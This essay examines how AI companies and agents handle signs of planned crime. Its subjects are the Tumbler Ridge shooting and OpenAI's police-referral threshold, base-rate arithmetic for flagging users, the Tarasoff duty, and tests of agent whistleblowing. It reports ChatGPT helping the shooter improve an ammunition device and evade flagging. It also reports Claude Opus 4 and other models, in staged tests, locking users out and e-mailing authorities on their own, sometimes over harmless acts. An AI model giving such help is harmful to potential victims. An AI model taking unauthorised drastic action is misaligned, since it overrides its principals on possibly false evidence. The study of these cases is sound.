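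Ahead of the convention's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the convention makes decisions by consensus.

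The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, a Patriot battery could still fire automatically at missiles, but governments would have to agree on where, for how long and under whose supervision.

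## Chatbots and agents that learn of a planned crime

A company that runs a chatbot usually has only a user's words to judge by, whereas a remote worker who sees a passenger fire what looks like a gun from a robotaxi is watching a possible crime as it happens. The crime a chatbot user describes may never take place. Staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, debated whether to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar eight months before she carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. According to the Government of British Columbia (2026), the attack left 27 others wounded.

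### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026), which credits the Wall Street Journal with breaking the story. Company leaders decided that the case didn't meet OpenAI's threshold for contacting police, according to Mother Jones (2026). The company banned the account but didn't alert the police.

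CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026) gives the threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The employees who wanted to call the police had used almost the same words to describe what they saw. They and their leaders seem to have disagreed about whether the conversations met that threshold. Straight Arrow's *Canadian officials grill OpenAI* notes that neither Canada nor the United States required AI companies to report threatening users to the police.

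After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the authorities had released her name. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who police the town, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026)). Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone is a poor default, because the company loses track of the user and nobody else starts monitoring them. Leaving the account open is also hard to defend, unless someone is watching it and the chatbot refuses to help.

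ChatGPT apparently did help the attacker. In November, Mother Jones published conversations from the months before the attack, in which the chatbot called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The magazine had reported in September that ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and told her how to avoid being flagged, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). Refusing such requests is much easier to justify than reporting the person who makes them, because a refusal does very little harm to a harmless user and doesn't require predicting whether the user will act.

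### A threshold that required the attack to be close

OpenAI reviewed the account eight months before the attack. Even a reviewer who had correctly predicted a shooting the following February could hardly have called it imminent. Requiring imminence suits a bomb threat, where the police have to move within minutes, but it works badly when someone prepares slowly. Months of warning would have helped the police, but under the rule, having that much time counted against alerting them.

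Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team two weeks after the attack and threatened legislation if the company didn't quickly improve its protocols, Carrier Management (2026) reports. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told the ministers that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", but that the company would refer the account to the police if it discovered it now. OpenAI said it had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated system.

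OpenAI's official wording has changed less than this suggests. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, its *Our commitment to community safety* said "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The newer wording is firmer, but it still requires the risk to be "imminent", and an outsider can't tell how loosely reviewers now interpret that word.

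O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have started to loosen its criteria before the attack. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to re-examine messages it had flagged over the previous year, and said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him this was already under way (The Logic). Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols.

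It is hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News. Another warning might not have led them to do more. But the police didn't know about the conversations. A referral would have let them consider the conversations together with the visits and the guns, which OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know about.

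### Lawsuits and inquiries

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter severely injured, filed a civil claim in March 2026. The family blames OpenAI for staying silent and for the design of ChatGPT, which the family says mirrored and affirmed the shooter's emotions. Seven families sued in the United States in April, and 30 people who were at the school followed on 2 September.

The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the RCMP and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved (Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him. OpenAI has asked the American court to send the cases to Canada,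 where most of the witnesses are (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)).

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California later that month. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It also wants the company to pay for a new school (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Altman had apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW).

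The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. In February, the office asked OpenAI for its policies and details of its chatbot's interactions with the shooter. It opened an investigation in June when the company didn't comply, and in September it ordered the company to hand over the information. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In November, the outgoing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming provincial government to continue the lawsuit.

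Whether or not the allegation about the global affairs team is true, it points to a weakness in the rule. A company that reports a user to the police also reveals that its product was involved, so its executives have a reason to stay silent. After a scandal, they also have a reason to report too much. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring companies to record each recommendation to call the police and, if it was overruled, who overruled it and why.

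### From an automatic flag to a phone call

OpenAI's April post describes the steps the company takes before reporting a case to the police. Automated tools, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, scan users' messages and behavior. A trained reviewer then reads a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. Cases with signs of serious harm go to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. The company decides whether to call the police only after this investigation. The post sets no time limit for any of these steps.

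The company treats self-harm differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring such cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It has since added people closer to the user:

| What the conversation suggests | Whom OpenAI may tell | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The user may attack others | The police | An imminent and credible risk of harm |
| An adult may harm themselves | A trusted contact | The user has named one, and reviewers see a serious safety concern |
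| A teenager is in acute distress | A parent | The family has linked the accounts |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the adult version. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to reach out to them directly. Human reviewers then check the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, with advice on how to check in but nothing from the chat itself.

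The user has consented and can withdraw at any time, which removes much of the privacy objection, as it does when a care robot's patient agrees to certain reports in advance. But the people most at risk may have nobody to name. An hour is also a long time for someone who has already taken an overdose, so ChatGPT has to direct the user to emergency services without waiting for the reviewers.

In September 2025 Altman said it would be "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about a suicidal minor whose parents OpenAI couldn't reach (ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*). Alerting the police is riskier than alerting a friend, because officers who arrive at the home of someone in crisis may frighten them or use force.

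Separate rules for harm to others and harm to oneself also depend on reviewers being able to tell the two apart, and Van Rootselaar harmed both self and others. A conversation about wanting to die may be the first sign of an attack, so the reviewer needs a way to transfer the case to the team that handles threats.

### How many innocent people an accurate detector flags

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if it looks for something rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has $N$ = 500 million users, and that $A$ = 100 of them will discuss an attack with it this year and then carry it out. The detector flags a share $s$ = 99% of these attackers and wrongly flags a share $f$ = 0.1% of everybody else. The share of flagged users who are real attackers is

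$$\frac{sA}{sA + f(N-A)} = \frac{99}{99 + 500{,}000} \approx 0.0002.$$

That is about one in 5,000. The rest include novelists, frightened students and people who are angry with their boss.

Human reviewers improve these odds a lot. If they report 90% of the real attackers and only 1% of the innocent people to the police, the police receive the names of 89 attackers and 5,000 innocent people, or about 56 innocent people per attacker. Reviewers may become less accurate over time, though, because reading 5,000 files for each real attacker is as monotonous as approving a coding agent's permission prompts.

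Looser criteria would also lead to more innocent people being reported. If reviewers referred every real attacker but also 5% of the innocent, the police would get ten more attackers and 20,000 more innocent people. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies can replace them with real ones. For child exploitation, by contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026. If companies regularly published the number of violence referrals and what the police found, outsiders could judge whether the threshold is close to right. The two kinds of report also rest on very different evidence, since an illegal image is itself proof of a crime, while a report of planned violence is a prediction.

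The police can narrow the list further before visiting anyone. Suppose half of the attackers have a police record of violence or of guns being removed from their home, compared with 2% of the innocent people. About 45 attackers and 100 innocent people would have such a record, so nearly one in three of them would be dangerous. This is a good argument for letting reviewers refer cases they can't settle alone. But the check would miss half of the attackers, and it would give the police the names of 5,000 innocent people.

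Whether the referrals do more good than harm depends on how many attacks they prevent and what happens to the innocent people reported. If they prevented one attack in ten, and each attack would have killed one person, the 89 correct referrals would save about nine lives a year, with some 560 innocent people reported for each life saved. Many people would accept that if being reported meant a polite conversation at the front door. But if one in 560 innocent people died because of a police visit, the referrals would cause about as many deaths as they prevented.

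### The therapist's duty to protect

The best-known legal argument for reporting comes from a murder in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

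In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The judges knew that therapists are bad at predicting violence, but they thought that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings.

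The families' case against OpenAI has much the same moral basis. A company that learns of a serious danger and can pass on a warning without much sacrifice seems to have a duty to do so. Having hundreds of millions of users doesn't excuse it from ignoring the few whose conversations a person has read. The base-rate problem is also weaker for those few, since a dozen reviewers had already looked at Van Rootselaar's conversations and some of them wanted to call the police.

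Still, a therapist has met the patient, often many times, and can ask another question, whereas a reviewer sees only text from an account that anyone in the household could have used. Poddar also had a particular victim in mind, and California has since narrowed a therapist's liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Such a rule might not cover a user who describes shootings without naming a person or place. In the Tarasoff case, the police did get a warning, but it didn't prevent the killing. A report can satisfy a reporting rule without protecting anyone if it goes to the wrong recipient or gives officers too little to act on.

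Justice William Clark, who dissented, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists if therapists had to report them, and that untreated patients would commit more violence. The economist Griffin Edwards found some evidence for this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), which compared American states over time and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. A comparison of states can't show why this happened, and other differences between them may have affected the result, but the estimate is a reason to doubt that mandatory reporting saves lives.

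Chatbots could have the same problem on a larger scale. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might pass conversations to the police, people were "incensed", Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism. Altman has guessed that as many as 1,500 people a week, or 78,000 a year, may talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. In the invented example, police referrals saved nine people. If fear of the police led one in 9,000 of those 78,000, or about nine people, to avoid a conversation that would have saved them, the referrals would save no lives overall. OpenAI doesn't send threats of violence and talk of suicide to the same recipients, but a frightened user may not know that. The objection is weaker if the chatbot isn't much help to such people, as several families who have sued OpenAI allege.

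Canadians disagree about whether the law should intervene. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, want the government to bring consumer chatbots under planned online safety legislation immediately. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) warns that making companies liable for failing to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage them to monitor users more closely. A company that can be sued for missing an attacker but not for making a false report will report too many people. A law could limit this by specifying what reviewers must find before they call the police and by giving wrongly reported people a way to clear their names.

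### Agents that e-mail the authorities

An AI agent with an e-mail account could skip the reviewers and contact the police itself. Anthropic described similar behavior in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Testers put the model in invented situations with evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and gave it access to a computer's command line and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or e-mailing journalists and law enforcement in bulk.

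In one published example, Claude worked with the records of an invented drug company and found signs that managers were falsifying the results of a clinical trial. Its instructions were to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. It sent the US Food and Drug Administration a summary of the evidence without first asking anyone at the company. Anthropic commented that such an intervention might be appropriate in principle but could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action.

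These tests don't show that Claude would report an ordinary user. The instructions nearly told it to make a report, the evidence was unusually clear, and the testers had given it a way to send e-mails. Later research found the same behaviour in other companies' models and examined what causes it. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave models staged evidence of misconduct and found that the rate of reporting to outsiders varied widely between model families. Telling an agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. Giving it a more complex task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered the rate. Whether an agent reports a company to the authorities may therefore depend on how the company worded its instructions as well as on what the company did.

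Anthropic followed up in October 2025 with Petri, a testing tool in which one AI model acts out scenarios with another and a third scores the conversations. Anthropic used it to test 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The models were more inclined to report wrongdoing when they had more freedom to act, and their reporting also depended on whether the organisation's leaders were involved. But some tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following the pattern of a whistleblower story instead of weighing the harm.

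A human whistleblower can usually check a suspicion by asking a colleague, looking in another file or waiting a week. An agent often sees only the documents for one task. It may not know that the lawyers have already approved a payment or that the suspicious spreadsheet is a training exercise. Someone could also plant false evidence so that the agent accuses a rival. In Anthropic's tests, the testers had invented the company and the evidence, and some models still sent the e-mails. An agent that can't tell a staged crime from a real one shouldn't be able to start a criminal investigation on its own.

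### Raise it, refuse, but don't report

Anthropic addressed the question in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it should raise its concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. It should not use deception or sabotage. It can report a concern to someone else if an authorized person has approved that kind of report and provided a channel for it.

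The constitution accepts that reporting severe misconduct to an outside body without permission could in principle be right, once Claude has exhausted other options. But for now, Anthropic wants Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option". The company's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. It acknowledges that an exemplary human professional might act differently. Elsewhere, the constitution says that every copy of a model has the same weights, so a mistake can recur in many places. A shared misjudgement could therefore lead to wrongful accusations against thousands of employers.

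Unlike OpenAI's rule, this one covers what the model does by itself. A company can forbid its model to call the police and still have employees review conversations and call the police themselves. If someone asks Claude how to make a knife in order to kill his sister, the constitution lets Claude refuse, address the threat and stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he then claims he was joking. But Claude can't warn the sister. Claude should at least refer someone whose life is in danger to emergency services, whatever the business that deployed it has instructed.

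There is a serious case against the ban. Large frauds usually need many people, and any of them may go to the authorities. If a company replaces its bookkeepers and laboratory staff with agents that never report anything outside the company, it loses employees who might have exposed the fraud. Refusal preserves part of that protection, since an agent that won't falsify a drug trial forces the managers to find someone who will. But refusal doesn't help patients who are already taking the drug, and the managers can give the work to a model that will do it.

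On present evidence the ban is still the better rule, because models that report a company for putting sugar in candy would overwhelm the authorities with false accusations. Companies could reduce the harm the ban allows by using the exception for approved channels. A hospital, for example, could let its agents send concerns to a compliance officer, and to an outside auditor if the concern is about management. The agent would attach the documents and continue with its other work, and a person would check the evidence before anyone called the police. The organisations most likely to commit fraud are the least likely to set up such a channel voluntarily, so a regulator would have to require it in industries such as drug testing, where hidden fraud can kill people.
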